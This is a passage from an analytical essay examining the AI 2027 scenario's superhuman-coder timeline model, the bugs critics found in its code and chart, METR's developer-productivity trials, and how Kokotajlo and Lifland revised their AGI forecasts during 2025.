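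## AI 2027's timeline model and chart, and the errors found in them

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors on 3 April 2025, continues its story to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Unlike his 2021 essay, it came with a quantitative model of when the decisive milestone would arrive, with code that anyone could run. Critics ran it and found mistakes, and the corrections moved one of the model's two main estimates by 27 months.

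### The story and its hinge

Kokotajlo's co-authors were Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Alexander rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, as in 2021, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

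The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but often get it wrong. Late that year, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world and trains Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. AI takes over more of the coding in early 2026, and China's government begins to concentrate its own AI effort a few months later. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

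Everything after March 2027 depends on the superhuman coder, so its date needs the most support. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets a demanding definition. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI has to carry out experiments but doesn't have to choose which are worth running.

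### Two ways to estimate the date

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In early 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need and how long each doubling would take, then counted the doublings needed to get there from 15 minutes. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. They ran the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from their ranges, which gave a spread of dates.

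Lifland's central guess for the required horizon was ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks. Both forecasters started with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The table shows what their central guesses imply before the other adjustments.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 10 work-years | 1.5 work-months |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | about 16 | about 10 |
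| Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last | 37 months | 29 months |

The model then shortens these waits, because the forecasters assumed AI would speed up AI research well before it could do all the coding. Lifland assumed that AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. In the model, half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI did not speed up. With everything included, both forecasters got a median of 2027.

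The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which people had worked for up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AI would score about as well as the best human. They then listed what such an AI would still be unable to do, and guessed how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each gap would take to close. Lifland's central guesses were:

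- 18 months to handle month-long projects
- 3 months to work in very large codebases
- 6 months to manage without ready-made tests of its work
- 1.4 months to juggle several connected projects
- 1.7 months to learn a company's specialised work
- 6.9 months to become fast and cheap enough
- 5.5 months for anything the list had missed

Lifland's median under this method was December 2028. He trusted it considerably more than the time-horizon method because it made the gaps explicit. But his estimates of the gaps were guesses about a technology that didn't exist yet. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a company that co-authored the forecast, used the same method and got a median of 2032. They thought that learning to work without ready-made tests would take 18 months, while Lifland estimated six.

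### Why the shape of the curve matters so much

Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and gave a 10% chance to doublings that get longer. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the previous one.

That sounds like a mild assumption, but it forces the time horizon to become infinite by a fixed date. Take a steeper version, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 15% shorter. The second takes 3.8 months, the third 3.3, and the total for all of them is

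4.5 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = 4.5 / 0.15 = 30 months.

The first ten doublings take the horizon from 15 minutes to about six work-weeks in 24 months. After twenty doublings and 29 months, it reaches 131 work-years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings fit into about the last five weeks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the model, the limit is 4.5 / 0.10, or 45 months.

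That formula does not include the starting horizon. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, objected that the curve would predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if AI could now manage only nanosecond-long tasks and needed to reach tasks a trillion years long. titotal wanted strong evidence before accepting a curve with that property.

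The authors reply that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings shorten as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. That resolves the nanosecond example, but the result still depends heavily on the estimate of the current doubling time. METR's long-run trend was a doubling every seven months, and starting with that doubling time would move the limit from 45 months to 70.

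### What the critics found

The first corrections were suggested or inspired by Peter Johnson, another outside critic. Lifland made them and dated them 7 May 2025. The largest changed how the model handles diminishing returns. In the new version, each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, so further progress keeps requiring more effort. That alone moved the time-horizon median about 13 months later. Together the changes moved it from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland put the revised forecast on the website without announcing it, for which he later apologised.

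titotal published on 19 June and went after the structure of the model as well as its numbers. One test was to run it backwards. A forecasting method that works from 2025 onwards should also give sensible values for earlier years, but titotal found that it put AI's effect on research speed in 2022 at about 0.6. Since 1 means no help from AI, this implied that AI had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the AI tools of 2022–2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

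titotal blamed the equation for the speed-up. The authors eventually traced the problem to a programming mistake. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow at a steady percentage rate, from 0.1 to 7.5. The code did this to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give:

- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

So the model greatly overestimated how much half-finished AI would help. Fixing this bug alone moved the median about nine months later. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the group's views as of early December 2025, says that testing the model on past years would have exposed the bug before publication. Lifland took responsibility for the bug.

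Together, the fixes, including Johnson's and a few small ones by the authors, moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes came from correcting mistakes, not from new evidence about AI, so the April model should have given roughly the later figures from the start. Its original result, that a superhuman coder was more likely than not by the end of 2027, depended on those mistakes.

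titotal also found that the benchmark half of benchmarks-and-gaps did almost nothing. The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026, but the simulation never used that result. The forecasters had typed in their own ranges, Lifland's running from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the omission of this from the write-up a falsehood, then apologised on learning that a table did give the ranges. The authors agreed that the explanation was unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little point, and they dropped it from their next model.

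### Conceding the bug and defending the model

Lifland first replied within five hours of the critique. He conceded several mistakes and offered titotal a $500 bounty, and Johnson received the same. He also said the criticisms weren't strong enough to move the authors' overall median significantly, but added that they hadn't had time to look closely at the section on speed-ups, which led to the nine-month bug. His judgment was premature, and he later added a note saying that a significant move was plausible after all, leaving both versions visible to readers.

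The later reply calls corrections of this size normal for a young field. It cites an earlier model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which fixing some badly wrong estimates would bring the median forward from about 2040 to about 2030. The authors also stress that 30% is still a substantial chance. That is true, but the conclusion they were defending, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was "a serious possibility", could have survived a much larger correction, unlike the 55% estimate.

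Lifland's personal median of 2030 was less affected by the errors. In August 2026, he wrote in an AI Futures Project update that he was glad he had set it later than the model's median.

The longest-running disagreement is over superexponential growth. titotal found four arguments for it in the original write-up and thought none of them justified this particular curve. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. The authors withdrew it after titotal pointed out that faster releases would make recent progress look faster than it was, which counted against their case. Another was that a sufficiently capable AI should have an infinite time horizon, since it would beat humans at tasks of every length. The write-up also said that "it’s not clear if infinite time horizons will ever be reached".

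By December the authors had made that doubtful argument their main one, and said they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. This looks suspicious, because their belief grew stronger after it had lost some of its original support. But they explained that they measure a task by how long it takes humans, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do any task humans can, however long it takes them, at a high enough success rate. If AI gets there with a finite amount of computing power and better algorithms, the horizon's doublings must get shorter at some point.

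That's a good argument that the doublings will shorten eventually, but it doesn't show when. They could stay constant from minutes to months and shorten only after that, which would be too late to do much to support a 2027 date. To test his intuitions, Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in time horizon would be, then worked out what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

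The data can't show which curve is right either. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. AI 2027's authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on their own blog.

Even estimating the current doubling time from two results is tricky. The AI Futures Project noted that the 80% horizon had risen from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 26 minutes for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. Counting from Claude's release in February gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the old, slow trend. Counting from the publication of the timeline model on 1 April, the AI Futures Project got about four months, which matches the recent, fast trend. But it counted 3.2 months between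 April and August instead of 4.2. The correct doubling time from that start date is about 5.3 months, which falls between the two trends.

titotal's broader complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a "shoddy toy model". The authors replied that such decisions can't be avoided. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, with or without a number, and they think a flawed model plus judgement is better than judgement alone. A commenter under titotal's post disagreed, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that Soviet output would overtake America's as a case in which a formal model was worse than none.

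Samuelson's example shows that a model can make guesses look more reliable than they are, and the AI 2027 model consisted largely of guesses. The authors conceded in December that the forecast had needed a clearer warning about this, and added one. But a stranger could run the model backwards and notice that something was wrong, which is impossible with a hunch. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, arguing that precise dates encourage overconfidence, and advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the advice but thought it hard to follow without at least a rough idea of the chance of AGI by 2030.

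### The curve on the chart

Far more people saw AI 2027's chart than its code. The chart appeared in a box on the scenario's website that explained why the authors forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027. It showed an upward curve through METR's measurements, and the caption said that each doubling of the time horizon got 15% easier. When OpenAI released new models soon after publication, Alexander wrote that the models had landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo called the results consistent with AI 2027's superexponential prediction but warned that it was far too early to judge.

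titotal noticed that the model used 10%, not 15%, and that nothing in the published code produced the curve. The chart also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest models. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. He had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time before the launch. When he compared it with runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it wasn't representative, and he said so publicly in his reply of 19 June.

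Months later the authors found that the curve didn't match its own caption either. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number, so between eight seconds and a few years this happens only a few times, compared with about twenty ordinary doublings. The drawn curve therefore bent upwards much less than intended. The authors had set it to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time, so with less bend it had to climb faster in 2025.

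This made a large difference when the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in February 2026. It reported that METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 0.66 times the pace of the drawn curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The group's overall grade across all its measures was about 65%.

The 1.04 is not a comparison with a corrected chart. A corrected chart would show the 15% curve described in the caption, which the authors drew in their December reply. That curve still rose faster in 2025 than the central run, though by much less than the original curve did. The February grading does not give a pace for the 15% curve.

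### Which curve was the commitment?

The central run has two points in its favor. The April 2025 code already determined how the model behaved, so the authors could not reshape it to fit later data, and the run came from their stated method, whereas the drawn curve came from a mistake. But the choice of which run counts as central is somewhat flexible, and the AI Futures Project's reply sets it up in two slightly different ways, one for testing the model on the past and one for comparing it with the chart. The April model also contained the speed-up bug. Without that bug, a run that still reached March 2027 would have needed to make up the time in some other way, perhaps with faster doublings from the start, and so might have set a harder standard for 2025.

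The drawn curve is the better standard for judging the forecast, because the public saw it and it gave a definite value for every month. Kokotajlo and Alexander had also used it to show that new results supported them. Nobody outside the project could have held the authors to a central run in April 2025, because they hadn't published one. Forecasters who take credit when data match a curve should also accept that they missed when later data fall below it, even if the curve turns out to contain a bug. By that standard, the time-horizon forecast for 2025 missed, and 0.66 is the right measure of the miss.

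The order of events makes bad faith unlikely, however. Lifland admitted that the curve didn't represent the model in June 2025, when the latest results still seemed to fit it and he had little to gain from the admission. The authors disclosed the logarithm bug in their December reply, before the February grading. They also point out that the drawn curve was harder to keep up with than the model, so using it in the spring had understated their case. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks they drew it to make the early data look better. By the time of the grading, though, the difference worked in their favour, since switching to the central run turned a shortfall of a third into a small lead.

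They published both figures, so a reader who rejects the change can use the old one, but their wording favoured the new one. In the grading, they describe time horizons as "on pace" for the central run and then as slower than "an erroneously graphed one", which makes the miss sound like a drafting error. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog later described a chart in which the first curve was labelled "Original (Erroneous)".

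Being on pace with the central run is also not strong evidence that its later part is right. Superexponential paths differ least from exponential ones early on, when doubling times have barely begun to shorten. According to the AI Futures Project, the central run has an 80% time horizon of about three work-weeks at the end of 2026. A path that the authors later built with their newer model, to match the same AI 2027 schedule, has a horizon of about a year at that date. A measured horizon of two work-months would be well ahead of the first path and far behind the second.

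## How the AI 2027 authors moved their medians later in 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the timeline model as only one input to their forecasts, so finding errors in it didn't determine how far their medians should move. Between the publication of AI 2027 in April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. They did so before any of their dates for AGI had arrived, because progress was slower than they had expected and they had found faults in their own reasoning.

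The AI Futures Project pieced the series together, partly from public statements and partly from memory.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 2032 | Drafts of the timeline model gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, and AI did better on RE-Bench |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and slower gains from pretraining |
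| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the finished model's medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in AI 2027. Lifland: early results from a new model |
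| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with each man's own adjustments |

When a forecaster named only a year, the group plotted the middle of that year, so Lifland's last step may just be rounding. Kokotajlo's April figure is his median for the "intelligence explosion", a slightly different event from AGI, and comes from Alexander's introduction to AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten.

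Kokotajlo and Lifland had spent years moving their medians earlier, from about 2070 and 2060 respectively. Kokotajlo had reached 2030 by the end of 2020, and he moved to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. Lifland moved to 2050 in July 2022, after he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and to 2035 by mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the last move, but thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted their views because he thought the field attracts people who expect AGI soon.

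### Kokotajlo's route to 2030

In January 2025 Kokotajlo revisited *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue in which Oliver Habryka had questioned him and two other forecasters. He wrote that in 2024 AI agents had improved faster than he had expected on the benchmarks he cared about, such as RE-Bench, but that big new models were arriving more slowly. GPT-5 had not appeared, and companies seemed to be getting less out of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He had expected that only at around the level of GPT-6. After weighing these developments, he left his median at 2027.

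A month later Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He said his main reason was Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument, but added that he probably found it convincing because events like the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions. This makes the revision hard to classify, since the same slowdown had not been enough to move him in January. The argument led Kokotajlo to a median one year later, while the model built on it led Lifland to an earlier one.

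His largest single step came in August, after he talked to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt explained his reasoning in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but it hadn't. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days during 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress had therefore sped up by about half, but this was less than Greenblatt had thought possible. He suspected that much of the speed-up was a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model.

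At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. By August he had lowered these to about 15% and 45%. The first change, from odds of 1 to 3 to about 1 to 5.7, is the right response to evidence that is nearly twice as likely if automation comes after 2028 as if it comes sooner. The same evidence barely changed his estimate for 2033. A year of steady progress had made very early dates less likely but had given little support to forecasts that AGI will take decades.

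Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's argument but kept an earlier date. According to Greenblatt, Kokotajlo saw a 35% chance that, before AI could do month-long tasks 80% of the time, superexponential growth would make time horizons double twice as fast as Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt gave this a 10% or 15% chance. They also disagreed about how long it would take to get from that capability to full automation of research engineering, which Greenblatt put at about two years. Kokotajlo's median still moved by about a year and a half, much further than Greenblatt's. This needn't mean he overreacted, because he had more of his probability on the next few years, which the evidence counted against most.

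By November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo was giving his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and said that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July, a month after saying that titotal's criticisms wouldn't significantly move the authors' overall median. He cited the corrections to the model and "downlift", a reference to a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

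*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, 246 in all, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could use other tools or none. METR paid them $150 an hour.

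The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. A negative S means that AI saved time. Before starting, the programmers expected S to be −24%. Economists predicted −39% and machine-learning experts −38%. The result was +19%, so the tasks took about a fifth longer with AI. The programmers didn't notice. After the trial they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

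The trial matters for timelines because Lifland's model had assumed that AI was already slightly speeding up the research that produces better AI. An S of +19% is a coding uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. If that held inside AI companies, this feedback loop hadn't started yet. The trial also undermined one of the easiest ways to measure the loop, asking programmers how much AI helps them.

But the trial alone can't justify a large revision. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from +2% to +39%, and the setting was hard for AI. The programmers already knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and the other nine remained unclear. They warned that the result didn't show that AI was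 useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one. Lifland didn't say how much of his two-year move was due to the trial.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, studying 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). S was −18% for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial had begun to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably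 made recruitment harder.

Since a fair comparison had become so difficult, METR turned to methods that took less effort. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, based on 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. Then, between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The distinction matters because someone with AI may spend time on things that are quick to make but not worth much, such as an interactive dashboard that the project didn't need.

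| Measurement | People | Speed or value with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, February to June 2025 | 16 programmers | Speed 0.84 |
| Follow-up from August 2025 | 10 returning programmers | Speed 1.22, probably too low |
| Follow-up from August 2025 | 47 new programmers | Speed 1.04, probably too low |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 staff members | Speed 1.5 to 13, on tasks done with Claude Code |
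| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed 3, value 1.4 to 2 |

The rows don't form a trend, because their methods differ as much as their dates. Survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff, who knew best how wrong such estimates had been, gave the survey's lowest. METR checked seven respondents who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see public work from only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Still, the two trials alone suggest that AI went from hindering experienced programmers in early 2025 to probably helping them by the end of the year. The first trial was therefore a reasonable argument in July 2025 for doubting that AI research had already sped up, but it had become a poor one by early 2026.

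### The model of December 2025

Lifland moved his median to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model that the group published at the end of December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had.

The new model has three stages. The first still relies on METR's time horizons. The forecaster chooses the horizon AI needs to replace a company's coding staff (the Automated Coder milestone), and the model estimates when AI will reach it based on growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). In the second stage, AI's research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Depending on the model's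 settings, it either reaches superintelligence within months or stalls until more computing power is available.

With Lifland's central estimates, the old time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings were getting shorter, and in September 2028 if they weren't. The new model gave December 2031, which is about three to five years later. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

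| What changed | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of how time horizons will grow, and of other inputs | About 1 year |
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | About 1 year |

The two-year item combines two changes. The new model handles diminishing returns more strictly, as the old model already did after the May 2025 corrections. It also gives half-finished AI much less credit for speeding up research, and about half of that reduction came from removing the bug in the old code. The last item in the table reflects a bottleneck, because a company whose AI writes code ten times as fast still has to wait for its chips to run the experiments.

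These five years overlap with the 27 months by which the earlier corrections had already moved the old model, because the group measured the five years from the April 2025 version, which still had the bug. The two figures therefore can't be added together.

The new model also widened the gap between automated coding and AGI. In April 2025 Lifland had added a year to his median for the superhuman coder to get his median for AGI. By the turn of the year he had the Automated Coder in mid-2032 and AGI in January 2035, two and a half years apart. The gap widened partly because the Automated Coder is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder and should come sooner. But the group had also become less confident of a rapid takeoff. The AI 2027 model had assumed that once AI took over research, each doubling of its research speed would take about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's central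 case, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last. The doublings still got faster in 38% of its simulations.

The group changed its headline milestone from superhuman coder to Automated Coder, a weaker milestone with an earlier date, which could have hidden part of the delay. It avoided this by also running the new model on the old milestone, which gave the December 2031 figure.

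The result still depends on the disputed assumption that time horizons will double faster and faster. With Kokotajlo's estimates, dropping that assumption made the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder five years later, in 2034. Replacing it with a constant doubling time of four months, which matched the recent trend, gave 2030.

Kokotajlo didn't fully believe the new dates, and he said he didn't trust the model much. He wrote that it clashed with his intuition that the Automated Coder was at most five years away and that events would follow the AI 2027 story with perhaps a year or two of delay, which would put AGI in 2028 or 2029. But he concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". His best-known forecast, the 2021 essay, had come almost entirely from intuition. This time he kept the model's median but widened the range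 around it, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

### Events, repairs and waiting

Slow progress and a correction to the forecasting model are both good reasons to change a predicted date, but only a revision made in response to slow progress shows that a disappointing year can change a forecaster's mind.

The AI Futures Project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. In the five-year breakdown, it attributed only 0.6 years to measured 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's old estimates implied. The lower projections for computing power and staff may also partly reflect new evidence, but most of the remaining change came from correcting the earlier modelling.

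That description fits Lifland better than Kokotajlo. Lifland's median was 2035 in mid-2024, before drafts of the timeline model helped bring it forward to 2032 and then 2031. He moved it back to 2033 when he corrected the model, and to 2035 when he replaced it. These changes seem to reflect flaws in the original model and their later correction, though events also played some part. AI's scores on RE-Bench impressed him in 2024, and METR's trial discouraged him in 2025. Over about eighteen months, his median showed almost no net change, so his move later in 2025 looks much less like a retreat when the preceding year is included.

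Kokotajlo had made most of the change to his median by August, four months before the new model came out. His reasons up to then were the pretraining slowdown, the benchmarks-and-gaps argument and Greenblatt's reading of the year's results. The new model can account for only the last year or so that he added to his median, and he added part of that in November, when he cited the pace of progress.

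Some of the shift also came from time passing without AGI. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about 29 months later, which put AGI nearly five years away instead of just over three. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, nine months without it would have moved his median nine months later. With the long-tailed forecast described earlier, the same wait would have moved it 18 months. New evidence and better arguments account for the remaining 11 to 20 months.

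The comparison changes if it starts from December 2022, when Kokotajlo's median was also 2027, about four and a half years away. From then until January 2026, a little over three years, his median moved about three and a half years. A constant yearly chance of AGI would have produced almost the same result. Good news in 2023 and 2024 may have kept his median at 2027 until the disappointments of 2025 offset it, or he may have been slow to move the date and then caught up all at once. The 2023 dialogue hints at such slowness. In it, Kokotajlo admitted that he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would pursue AGI as fast as it could, and said that this pushed things back "by a few years", yet his median was the same as a year earlier. Without knowing what good news he set against that admission, nobody can say which explanation is right.

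### What they had said would change their minds

The size of these revisions would be easier to judge if the authors had said in advance how far a late milestone should move their medians. The nearest thing to that before 2025 is the 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra (then at the funder Open Philanthropy) and Erdil (then at the research group Epoch). Asked how long it would be until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, they gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years respectively.

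Kokotajlo proposed a story in which superintelligence arrives in late 2026, and asked what probability each of them would give to AGI by 2027 as each stage of the story came true.

| Stage of the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model than GPT-4, able to use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Third quarter of 2024: a general assistant that people rave about | 65% | 37% | 12% |
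| Early 2025: a still bigger model that can play some new games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025: an AI that millions treat as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Third quarter of 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These commitments cover only what Kokotajlo would believe if the stages arrived on time. Working out what he should have believed when one didn't also requires knowing how likely he had thought it was, and he never gave that probability for the popular assistant. Suppose the first stage had happened, so that he was still at 50%. The assistant's arrival on time would raise him to 65%. Its absence should lower him to about 44% if he had given it a 30% chance of arriving on time, or to about 28% if he had given it a 60% chance.

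Cotra wrote in early 2025 that AI agents were still useless to her, though she had expected to have one by then that could book flights and restaurants. Someone else commented that Kokotajlo's story looked too aggressive for 2024. Kokotajlo replied that it had been a thought experiment and that his median was about a year slower. He added that "What 2026 Looks Like" had put the arrival of useful assistants in 2026, and that he expected them only a year or two before superintelligence. If so, he had presumably thought an assistant in 2024 fairly unlikely, and its absence should have changed his forecast by only a few percentage points. That is compatible with leaving his median at 2027, but he gave this explanation after the event, and the 2023 numbers are not enough to confirm it.

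Cotra and Erdil both shortened their timelines, while Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster of the three, soon lengthened his. Cotra shortened hers because AI had mastered tasks lasting a few hours about twice as fast as she expected, and she said she would have reached Kokotajlo's dates if practical assistants had arrived too. Erdil cut his median for remote work from 40 years to 30.

In 2023, Kokotajlo set a rough limit on his own revisions. Cotra and Erdil thought that allowing for unexpected delays meant multiplying the time remaining. Kokotajlo thought it meant something like "add three years", because people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. He said he could be persuaded to make his date a few more years later, but found it very implausible that he should add fifteen. He later added about three and a half years, which was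 within his limit, although the limit didn't specify what should persuade him to move.

In early 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year AI would probably "crush" RE-Bench and write machine-learning papers by itself, though most would be buggy and unimportant. He thought it would be able to do this work properly perhaps two years later. He didn't say how much he would lengthen his timelines if the prediction for 2025 failed.

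In 2025, both authors moved their medians in a sensible direction and gave their reasons. Neither had committed beforehand to a rule for updating his forecast, so the size of his revision can't be checked against one.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed the evidence that would next change his timelines. AI companies' revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would favour shorter timelines, and revenue only doubling or less would favour longer ones. He thought growth in time horizons would more likely than not slow within a year or two, so if it continued at its recent pace, he would also shorten his timelines. He suspected that the recent speed-up came from a burst of spending on reinforcement learning that companies couldn't sustain, so he did not treat it as the start of the superexponential growth his theory predicted. Above all, he wanted regular studies of how much AI helps programmers,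 but METR was finding at the time that programmers would no longer work without AI for long enough to measure this.

The list gives the direction of each update but not its size, and it doesn't cover revenue growth between twofold and fourfold. In the same post, he said he had private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to return to it within one to three months and expected to shorten his timelines then. This is odd, because a forecaster who expects to move his median earlier on average should already have moved it. He left his median where it was, and his next revision moved it earlier, as he had expected.

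## Whether AI 2027 had predicted 2027

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress was running behind the AI 2027 scenario, but added, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". This sounded like an excuse to people who had taken the title as a forecast. If he had made this up once the forecast began to look bad, he would have been changing his old claim to protect his reputation, which would be worse than revising his median forecast.

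### The reaction in November

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the remark as an admission of defeat. He had called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, and now wrote that the United States had been building its policy and economy around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods".

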